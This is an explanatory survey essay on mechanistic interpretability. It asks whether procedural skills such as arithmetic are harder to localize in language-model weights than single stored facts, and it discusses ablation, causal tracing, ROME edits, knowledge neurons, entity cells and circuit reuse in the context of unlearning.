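# Whether procedural skills are harder to localize than stored facts

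## What counts as a fact, a skill and a location in a network

In research on large language models, localization means trying to find which parts of a network a given ability depends on. A language model is a very large mathematical function that continues text, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A trained model can supply facts, such as the capital of France, and carry out tasks, such as adding two numbers or writing a short program. Researchers disagree about whether skills like these are harder to localize than single facts. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, and much of it arises because "localized" can refer to several different properties.

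Much of the interest in this question comes from unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or ability. In the usual set-up, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a forget set of prompts and answers represents what the model should lose, and a retain set represents what it should keep. The loss should extend to paraphrases of the forget prompts, and the procedure should take less compute than training a new model on cleaned data. Two problems are common. What the model should lose may share structure with what it should keep (entanglement), and the ability may return after further training (relearning). People worry most about hazardous domain competence, the facts and skills that together let a model give real help with a dangerous task in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Because this competence includes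 both facts and skills, it matters whether one is harder to find and remove.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the effect of layer $\ell$ as

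$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the input from the layer below, and $h'_\ell$ is that input plus the attention step's output. Each layer only adds to the running total, called the residual stream, which every part of the network reads from and writes to. Apart from a rescaling step that the formula leaves out, the vector at the top is the original token vector plus the output of every part below. Localization is conceivable because a researcher can delete one term of this sum and see what changes. But later terms depend on earlier ones, so deleting one term also alters those that follow.

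Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. In "The capital of France is", a head can carry information about France to the last word, where the model predicts the next word. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, follows the attention step and processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much wider list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. Each entry in the wide list is called a neuron. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Roughly speaking,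 MLPs transform the information that heads bring in, and they often retrieve facts.

Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off or edit: a head, a neuron, a layer, an expert, or a direction in the weights. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers. Researchers use directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, but the practical difficulty exists whether or not it is correct. An ability that involves hundreds of neurons may take only a few directions to describe, so a claim of localization means little unless the researcher specifies the type of component.

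A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated sequences, such as continuing A B C A B with C. One head writes information about each token into the position after it, and a head in a later layer uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B and copy it. Primitives are general-purpose operations that several tasks can use, such as copying a token in this way or fetching an operand from a sum.

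### Facts and skills

A fact association is one stored link between a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A procedural skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task on inputs the model has not seen before. For example, a model has the skill of addition if it can correctly add numbers such as 4,817 and 2,659 when that particular sum did not appear in its training text. Researchers test a fact by asking for the same object in several wordings, and a skill by giving the model new problems and counting the correct answers. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They use "capability" only for behaviour that does not rest solely on factual knowledge or memorization, and their examples include mathematics, code, rhyming and swearing.

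The contrast between facts and skills resembles the one philosophers draw between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. A person can state a fact in a sentence but shows a skill by performing it. *Capabilities* (2024), a proposed classification of what people and things can do, counts know-how and skill as capabilities, whose distinguishing features include that they may go unused and that they come in degrees. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how is a form of knowing that, but researchers can run localization experiments without settling the question, because the experiments require only two kinds of test input. In the network, both abilities consist of weights that make some continuations more probable than others.

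The line between facts and skills is blurry. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that "Paris is the capital of France" is memorized in the sense that it is a specific piece of information, but general in the sense that the model can produce it in wordings that were not in its training data. Arithmetic yields new answers but may rely on rules and basic results remembered from training. A model might calculate 7 × 8 or might have the product stored. Writing a program takes skill, but it also requires knowing the names of many library functions. Labeling a test set "skill" therefore does not guarantee that the model solves it by a procedure.

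### How researchers look for a location

The most direct method is ablation, which means switching a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Bair and colleagues measure the importance of a head as the accuracy of the intact model minus its accuracy without that head. A large drop shows that the model in its current form depends on the head for that task, but not what the head computes. A head can also affect a task by making the model worse at it. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) searches for heads whose removal improves performance. Switching off at most three heads in SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4 to 83.5 percent on questions that were not used to choose the heads.

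A null result from ablation is even weaker evidence. Other components may hold the same information or compensate for the loss, so the model may have been using the component even if its performance doesn't drop. Results also depend on what replaces the component's output. The rest of the network may rarely receive a zero there, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input. Some researchers instead substitute the component's average output or its output on another prompt.

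Restoring activations, also called activation patching, works in the opposite direction. An activation is the output of a component on a particular input. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, say with Italy in place of France. In a further run on the corrupted prompt, the researcher puts back the saved activations of one component and measures how much of the original answer returns:

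$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 on the clean prompt, 0.1 on the corrupted one and 0.5 after patching, the component has recovered half of the difference. Causal tracing, the technique behind the best-known claims about where facts are stored, is a version of this method. Patching gives causal evidence, but only about the contrast between the two prompts. A component that responds only to the words "capital of" does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on it. Recovery also doesn't prove that a component stores the fact, since it can pass on information held in weights elsewhere.

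Both methods need a separate run for each component or group they test, which becomes expensive with thousands of heads and far more neurons. Gradient attribution is a cheaper estimate. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error, its loss $L$, changes as each weight changes slightly. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, define the ablation score of a group of weights $g$ as the absolute change in average loss when they remove the group, and where that is too costly they estimate it by

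$$\hat{s}_g = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot(\theta_g^* - \theta)\right|$$

where $\theta$ stands for the present weights and $\theta_g^*$ for the weights with group $g$ at zero. One gradient calculation serves for every group. The price is an assumption that the slope at the present weights holds all the way down to zero, which in a nonlinear network it need not. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, use a more careful variant that scales a neuron's activation up from zero to its actual value in steps and adds up the gradients along the way. Even so, the result is an estimate of what an intervention would do, and it is best treated as a shortlist for actual ablations.

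Probing is a weaker test, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property, such as whether a country is in Europe, from the activations at one place. Success shows that the information is there but not whether the model uses it, so Barez and colleagues recommend probes for generating hypotheses. A researcher can turn a probe into a causal test by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction and checking whether the model performs worse.

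None of the four methods provides a known correct location to check its results against. Boglioni and colleagues warn that it is circular to treat one attribution method's output as the true location and grade other methods against it, because the grade then measures only agreement between methods. They instead train details about invented people into weights they chose beforehand, so they already know the true location.

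### What "localized" can mean

Concentration is the degree to which an ability depends on a small share of the components. When Bair and colleagues switched off five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by about 41 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by about one. Two of those heads alone accounted for a drop of 35 points. This result shows that the ability is concentrated in a few heads, but it doesn't show how many neurons the ability requires.

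Consistency is the degree to which the same components turn up when researchers probe the ability with different inputs. Huang and colleagues tested it for facts by having another model rewrite each of 1,000 factual prompts four times, locating components for every version, and comparing the results pair by pair. Barez and colleagues propose a related score that measures whether ablating one fixed set of components has the same effect under every paraphrase. For one input, the score is the square of the average effect divided by the average of the squared effects. If the ablation lowers performance by 40 points on two wordings and has no effect on two others, the score is 400/800, or 0.5.

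Comparing facts with skills on this property takes care because two wordings of a fact share an answer, whereas two sums share only an operation. Researchers also average attribution scores over many inputs to reduce noise, and it is easy to collect thousands of sums but not thousands of natural ways to ask for the capital of France. A skill's steadiness could therefore come partly from averaging over more inputs.

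Exclusivity is the degree to which other abilities do not depend on the components in question. The closest measure in the survey by Barez and colleagues is specificity, which is the size of an ablation's effect on the target divided by the sum of its effects on the target and the control tasks. An ablation that lowers performance by 40 points on the target and 5 points on each of two controls scores 40/50, or 0.8. The score depends heavily on the choice of controls.

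A component that is important for one task is often important for others too. Bair and colleagues found what they call universal heads, mostly in the first two layers. Switching off a single one in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general language, and the model began to repeat itself. An experimenter who tested only mathematics would have mistaken it for a head specialized for mathematics. Experimenters can also wrongly assume that tasks share components. After reviewing earlier work on shared components, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that reuse across tasks does occur, but that nobody should presume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

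There remains the difference between necessary and sufficient. A set of components is necessary if the ability fails without it, and sufficient if the ability works with it alone. Both come in degrees:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{score without the set}}{\text{intact score}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{score with only the set}}{\text{intact score}}$$

The five maths heads are necessary in this sense but far from sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. This is normal. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour. Necessity and exclusivity matter most for removing an ability, but extracting it into a small specialized model, as Michaud and colleagues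 hope to do, also requires sufficiency.

### An invented network of 100 components

Suppose a researcher wants to locate one fact and one skill in a network with 100 components. The fact is that Paris is the capital of France, and the skill is adding three-digit numbers.

With the prompt "The capital of France is", the search returns components 12, 31, 47 and 80. With "France is governed from the city of", it returns 12, 31, 55 and 93, so rewording the prompt changes half of the set. Three of the original four components affect nothing else that the researcher tests.

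Testing a model on one batch of sums identifies ten components involved in addition, and testing it on a fresh batch identifies nine of the same ten. Only two of the original ten are used just for addition. The other eight read digits, copy numbers from earlier in the prompt or keep track of position, and the model also relies on them to write programs and handle dates.

| | Fact: France, capital, Paris | Skill: adding three-digit numbers |
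|---|---|---|
| Concentration (components found) | 4 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Consistency (overlap between two searches) | 2 of 4 = 50% | 9 of 10 = 90% |
| Exclusivity (found components that no other tested ability needs) | 3 of 4 = 75% | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| Necessity | 1 − 0.08/0.80 = 0.9 | 1 − 18/90 = 0.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.04/0.80 = 0.05 | 9/90 = 0.1 |

The scores behind the last two rows are the probability of "Paris" for the fact and the percentage of correct sums for the skill.

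Whether the skill is harder to localize depends on the criterion. The table shows that the skill is easier to find in the same place again (90 percent, against 50 for the fact) but harder to remove without harming other abilities (20 percent against 75). A study that reported only necessity and sufficiency would show little difference between the two.

Removing the fact and removing the skill would also fail in different ways. Switching off components 12, 31, 47 and 80 suppresses "Paris" under the original wording, but 55 and 93 still work, and the answer may come back when a user rephrases the question. Switching off the ten addition components stops the model from adding but also impairs some of its programming. The researcher could avoid that by switching off only the two components used solely for addition, but the model might then still add, though less well.

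### The three positions

Some researchers argue that a skill is harder to isolate than a single stored fact because it is assembled from general primitives that many tasks share. The main support for this view here comes from experiments by Michaud and colleagues, in which subtasks were often entangled within a network. Huang and colleagues argue the opposite, that researchers can localize a capability, because many inputs point to the same neurons, but cannot localize an individual fact. Work by Merullo and colleagues supports a different division, between narrow and shared machinery. They found that arithmetic and fact recall both rely on specialized directions in the weights, while logical reasoning largely does not.

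In the table's terms, the argument from shared primitives is about exclusivity and the argument from many inputs is about consistency, so evidence for one does not refute the other. Work on narrow and shared machinery also concerns exclusivity, but it sorts abilities by the machinery they use and does not assume that all skills fall on the same side. Comparing skills with facts also assumes that a single fact has a location. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) question this in *Knowledge Localization*, arguing that assigning a fact to a few "knowledge neurons" may be too rigid.

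## How far a single fact has a place in the weights

Whether skills are harder to localize than facts depends partly on how well researchers can localize facts. Early experiments seemed to locate single facts in particular layers, or even in a handful of neurons, but follow-up work found that the methods used provided weaker evidence than it had seemed. The newest experiments find small sets of components that have a strong and fairly selective effect on one fact, but the effect mostly holds for one way of asking about it.

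### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that carry a fact while a model completes a sentence about it. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of swapping in another subject. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the clean run, the model is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less probable. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token. The total effect is the drop in the correct answer's probability from the clean run to the corrupted run, and the indirect effect is how much of that drop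 the restored activation reverses. The indirect effect divided by the total effect is the recovery score of activation patching.

Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States near the end of the network also mattered at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. The effect in the middle layers was a new finding and seemed to come mostly from the MLPs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When the researchers held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped.

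Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has memorized about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Tracing measures activations, so it leaves open which weights hold the fact. To test this, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that represents the subject is the key, and the output $Wk$ is the value, meaning the information the layer adds about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

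1. Find the key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
2. Find a value $v_*$ by searching for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key now returns the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

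$C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other stored values small. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a column times a row.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the false object to the true one in essentially every case, and on 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it still preferred the true object 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9 percent on paraphrases but only 40.4 percent on similar subjects. ROME's edits generalized best in the middle layers at the last subject token, roughly the location tracing had identified, and Meng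 and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation of the tracing results.

ROME's edits work in only one direction, a limitation that matters for what counts as one fact. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

### Knowledge neurons

A year earlier, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had tried to localize facts to individual neurons. They used BERT, an older Google model that fills in a missing word, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. They scored neuron $i$ in layer $l$ with integrated gradients:

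$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\overline{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

$P_x(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer to prompt $x$ when the neuron takes the value in brackets, and $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the neuron's normal value. The score adds up gradients as $\alpha$ raises the neuron from zero to its normal value, as in the method of Huang and colleagues. Because only this neuron changes, the exact integral equals the probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with it at zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps, so their score estimates the effect of ablating a single neuron.

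*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* scores neurons by how much they contribute to the model's prediction of the correct answer. For each prompt, it keeps the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top one, then keeps only those that recur across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. Two neurons remained for (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and the average was 4.13 per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent.

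Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average neuron count fell between two and five, so the small count partly reflects their choice. Their filter also drops neurons that depend on the wording, so some of the consistency comes from the filter itself. The 29 percent drop, a necessity score of about 0.3, leaves most of the answer's probability in place.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. It traced the difference between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons in BERT, one for singular and one for plural. Agreement in number applies to any noun, so it is closer to a skill than to a fact. Since the search finds a few neurons for both, it can't show that facts are especially local. The paper also found that suppressing such neurons shifted probabilities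 but rarely changed the word the model chose.

Niu and colleagues also criticized ROME. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete the reversed statement correctly, and an edit that changes who treats a toothache should also change who treats tooth pain. The edits often failed these tests, and Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. That conclusion may be too strong on the question of location, because a model could store a fact and its reverse as separate associations, and the edit would then have changed only one of them.

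A replication described in *Darkness Visible* (2026) casts more doubt on whether these neurons store facts. It applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 prompts in one layer of a different model. Eight neurons each appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers included cities, a planet and a chemical symbol. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 points on average, because these neurons favoured function words such as "the". They seem to have large gradients because they control what kind of word comes next, not because they store a particular fact. The test was small, and BERT, the model in the original study, may work differently because it reads text in both directions.

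### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of storage

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They measured both the tracing effect and ROME's success at nine layers. The facts were more scattered across layers than the averages had suggested. For many, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods normally target.

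Tracing hardly predicted where edits would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent.

Tracing added little even when there was plenty of variation left to explain. ROME alone could have produced a ceiling effect, because it scored above 96 percent at every layer except the last, but Hase and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, and they tested erasing and strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation, leaving 41.5 percent unexplained. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It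 was no more useful for erasure, which matters most here because it is closest to unlearning.

An edit may succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact because a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh what the others contributed. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris may override "Seattle" in the output while leaving the original association intact.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more specific mechanism, using a tiny network as an example. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden number has no connection to the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the input is 3 and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5, along the diagonal direction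 between the first two numbers. The hidden numbers change from $(3, 0, 3)$ to $(4, 1, 3)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though neither of the numbers the patch changed normally carries the input to the output. The patch changes the output by making the second number nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patches along a single direction could make the model replace a fact's correct object with a false one, but they lost their effect once the experimenters removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output. The paper also shows that ROME edits in a wide range of middle layers are roughly equivalent to such patches. These edits should therefore exist in many layers, whether or not those layers help recall the fact.

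Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, a general behaviour. In a seven-billion-parameter model, they selected 16 attention heads that seemed to encode whether an answer was true. Simple edits worked much better at these heads than at random ones, but when they optimized the edits for each location, random heads were often just as good. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads matched fine-tuning across the whole model. So a successful edit is evidence about location only if equally well-optimized edits elsewhere fail.

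This doesn't prove that tracing is wrong. Hase and colleagues interpret tracing as showing where information travels, and editing as showing where to intervene. Neither method can establish where the fact is stored, so Boglioni and colleagues plant facts in weights they choose.

### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to a person, place or other named thing. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact, whereas Yona, Barzilay and colleagues kept the entity fixed and varied the attribute in the prompt, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".

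The search covered 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. For each prompt, the researchers recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name and converted its activation to a standard score $z$, using 399 unrelated prompts as the reference. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

which favours neurons that respond both strongly and steadily. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a neuron scores 50. If the standard deviation is 5, it scores only 20. The top neuron becomes the candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers, 99 percent of the candidates were in the first six layers, well below the middle layers that tracing had highlighted in GPT-2 XL.

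To test a candidate neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors down to −3. On a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is recall for an unfamiliar name, recall about Barack Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. But a factor of −3 is harsher than switching a neuron off, because it reverses the activation and triples its size. The result shows that the model is sensitive to the neuron, but it may overstate how much recall depends on that neuron.

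The injection test replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". The researchers gave X the average activations of many entities, then set one cell to the value it takes for Obama. They scored a question as correct if the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. On 109 questions the model could answer when given the name, injecting the right cell succeeded 63.3 percent of the time. Injecting another entity's cell succeeded 1.8 percent of the time, as did using the average activations alone.

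A single neuron can therefore determine whom the model takes a question to be about. The neuron is not sufficient on its own, though, because every other component was still available to retrieve the answer. Yona and colleagues also chose the injection strength separately for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from the average, and they acknowledge that this could make the results look better than they are.

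An entity's neuron usually stays the same when its name is written differently. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. The short and full forms of FBI also shared a neuron, as did the name Paris in several scripts. After instruction tuning, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron. Results in other model families were much weaker. Only 40 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B passed the suppression test, and five of those passed the injection test. In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of 131 did. The evidence also comes from one dataset of popular entities, with two prompts per entity and scores based mostly on the first token of the answer.

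Even a perfect entity cell would not be the location of a single fact. The Obama cell helps the model answer questions about Obama's wife, birthplace and party, so suppressing it damages all of those answers. Removing only the fact about his wife would require changing a later stage of the computation, where the model combines the person with the relation. Some cells also respond to more than one entity. Madrid shares its cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy, which suggests that these neurons partly detect words.

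### The same fact in different tasks and languages

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied individual facts more directly. They asked whether a model uses the same components for a fact when it answers an open question, fills in a blank, picks from a list or judges a statement true or false. For each fact and task, they used an optimization procedure to select a small set of neurons and attention heads. The procedure favoured sets whose removal spoiled the target answer without affecting other facts in that task or the same fact in other tasks. Putting the set's saved activations back into the model also had to restore the answer when placeholder letters replaced the subject.

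The procedure found such sets in all four models the researchers tried. In one typical case, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set cut accuracy on its target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task, and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 8 percent. The sets for different tasks barely overlapped. In the three models where they measured overlap, two sets for the same fact shared on average 5 percent of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4 percent for random sets from the same layers.

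This is good evidence that a fact has some task-specific parts, but weaker evidence that it has no shared part. The search penalized any set that affected other tasks, so it would tend to miss a shared part if one existed. Elhelo and colleagues tested the sets on wordings and facts not used in the search. The sets are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the search, but these tests don't show what the search left out.

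They therefore also looked at training. If all tasks drew on one store, a model that learned a fact through one task should be able to use it in every other task it could already do. In OLMo-3-7B, this did not happen in 47.9 percent of 1,031 combinations. However, the figure depends on a low threshold, since a model counted as able to do a task once it reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts. Many facts could be missing at that point simply because the model was still learning the format.

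A fact is even harder to remove when the model reasons before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing that task's own components from Google's Gemma-2-9B cut accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 percent when it first reasoned step by step. Removing another task's components lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned than when it didn't, so the model was probably retrieving the fact in other ways.

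It is less clear whether a fact has the same place in the weights across languages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a model that could state in Arabic, but not in English or Swahili, that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia. The paper attributes such failures to "language-specific silos". But a model can retrieve a fact and still fail to express it. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), the correct answer first became more likely in both English and the language of the question, and the model settled on the language of the question only in later layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) identifies cases where a model formed the right answer in English and then produced a wrong one in the target language, which is compatible with a single store shared across languages.

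In other cases the model never formed the English answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that recall in OLMo-7B depended mainly on how often a fact appeared in training, regardless of language, with some transfer from English for rare facts. This is consistent with the model learning some facts separately in each language and sharing others across languages. Elhelo and colleagues consider how models store facts across languages a largely open question.

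### How strong the baseline is

Facts are fairly concentrated in the weights, but how concentrated is hard to quantify, because Dai and colleagues tuned their thresholds to obtain a few neurons and Elhelo and colleagues' procedure rewarded small sets. No one knows how many such sets a fact has either, so a small set could be one of several copies. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating the search within a task while excluding the components already found, but no one has done this yet.

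Consistency depends on what changes between prompts, and it is poor across tasks. Within one task, sets that Elhelo and colleagues found using five wordings also worked on two new ones. This looks better than the result of the paraphrase test by Huang and colleagues, but that test searched separately for each wording, and searching over five wordings at once favours components that the wordings share. Wording still had a large effect on the answers of the final OLMo-3-7B, accounting for 39 percent of the variance in the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with 35 percent for the fact being asked about.

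Facts look strongest on exclusivity. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Elhelo and colleagues scored entanglement from 0, where an ablation destroys the target and affects nothing else, up to 1. The average was 0.11 when the model had to produce the answer and 0.21 when it had to choose or judge one. But their controls were other facts of the same kind and the same fact in other tasks. They did not check whether removing a fact's components also harmed arithmetic or programming, and a fair comparison with skills would need that test. On present evidence, a skill could match a fact's consistency fairly easily, but it would need unusually separate components to match a fact's exclusivity.

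## The case that skills are built from parts shared with other tasks

Switching off one fact's components mostly spares the other facts that researchers have tested. The composition argument holds that skills are harder to separate:

1. A procedural skill is a composition of primitives.
2. Other tasks use the same primitives, and the same components carry them out.
3. Removing a component damages every task that needs it.
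4. A fact association has no such dependents, since no other task needs the link between France and Paris.
5. A skill is therefore harder to remove cleanly than a fact.

The evidence for the four premises is uneven, and the conclusion would not follow even if all of them were true.

### Two tasks that mostly use the same heads

The best-known evidence of reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 384 attention heads. In the name task, the prompt mentions that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the colour task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. Both tasks require the model to choose among several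 words in the prompt and copy the right one.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick located the heads with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that isolates what a head does by itself. It holds later heads at their original values, except for those whose response the researcher wants to measure. They began with the heads that directly affected the answer, then looked for the heads that affected those, and continued back through the network.

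The two circuits go through similar stages. Early heads detect that a word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", has appeared before. Heads in the middle layers then guide the choice. In the name task, inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about. Finally, mover heads copy the chosen word to the output.

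To measure overlap, the researchers took the most important 2 percent of heads at each stage for each task. The two lists together contained 32 heads, of which 25 (78 percent) were on both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the probability of the repeated name were only on the name task's list, and three content gatherers were only on the colour task's list.

An intervention provides stronger evidence than the count. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6 percent of the colour questions correctly, partly because the inhibition heads spread their signal over both right and wrong colours. When the researchers forced the four heads from the name task to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent and the model made no new mistakes. The heads could evidently do the same job in a task with different content.

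The 78 percent figure covers only the attention heads in two tasks, though, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick chose the colour task because its strategy seemed similar to that of the name task. They also examined a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The circuit for that task relies heavily on MLPs. Of its 18 components, only three were also in the name task's circuit and four in the colour task's.

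The overlap also varied with model size. When each original task's heads were ranked by their direct effect on the answer, the two tasks shared five of their top ten in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the top heads in XL were still mover heads, so the tasks may have used the same kind of operation in different places. A large model could have several copies of a primitive. Removing the copies that one task uses might then leave other tasks intact, but the remaining copies might also keep that task working.

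### Whether models combine primitives

Overlap alone doesn't show that a model builds complex skills from simpler ones. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) examined whether a small model, with about 58 million parameters, does this. They trained it on ten operations, such as copying, reversing or repeating a string of symbols. For each operation, they searched for a small set of activations that could perform it with all other activations fixed at their average values.

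The copying circuit was the smallest, and it lay largely inside the other circuits. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90 percent accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat. Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could perform "echo", which writes the last symbol twice, but their union could 78 percent of the time.

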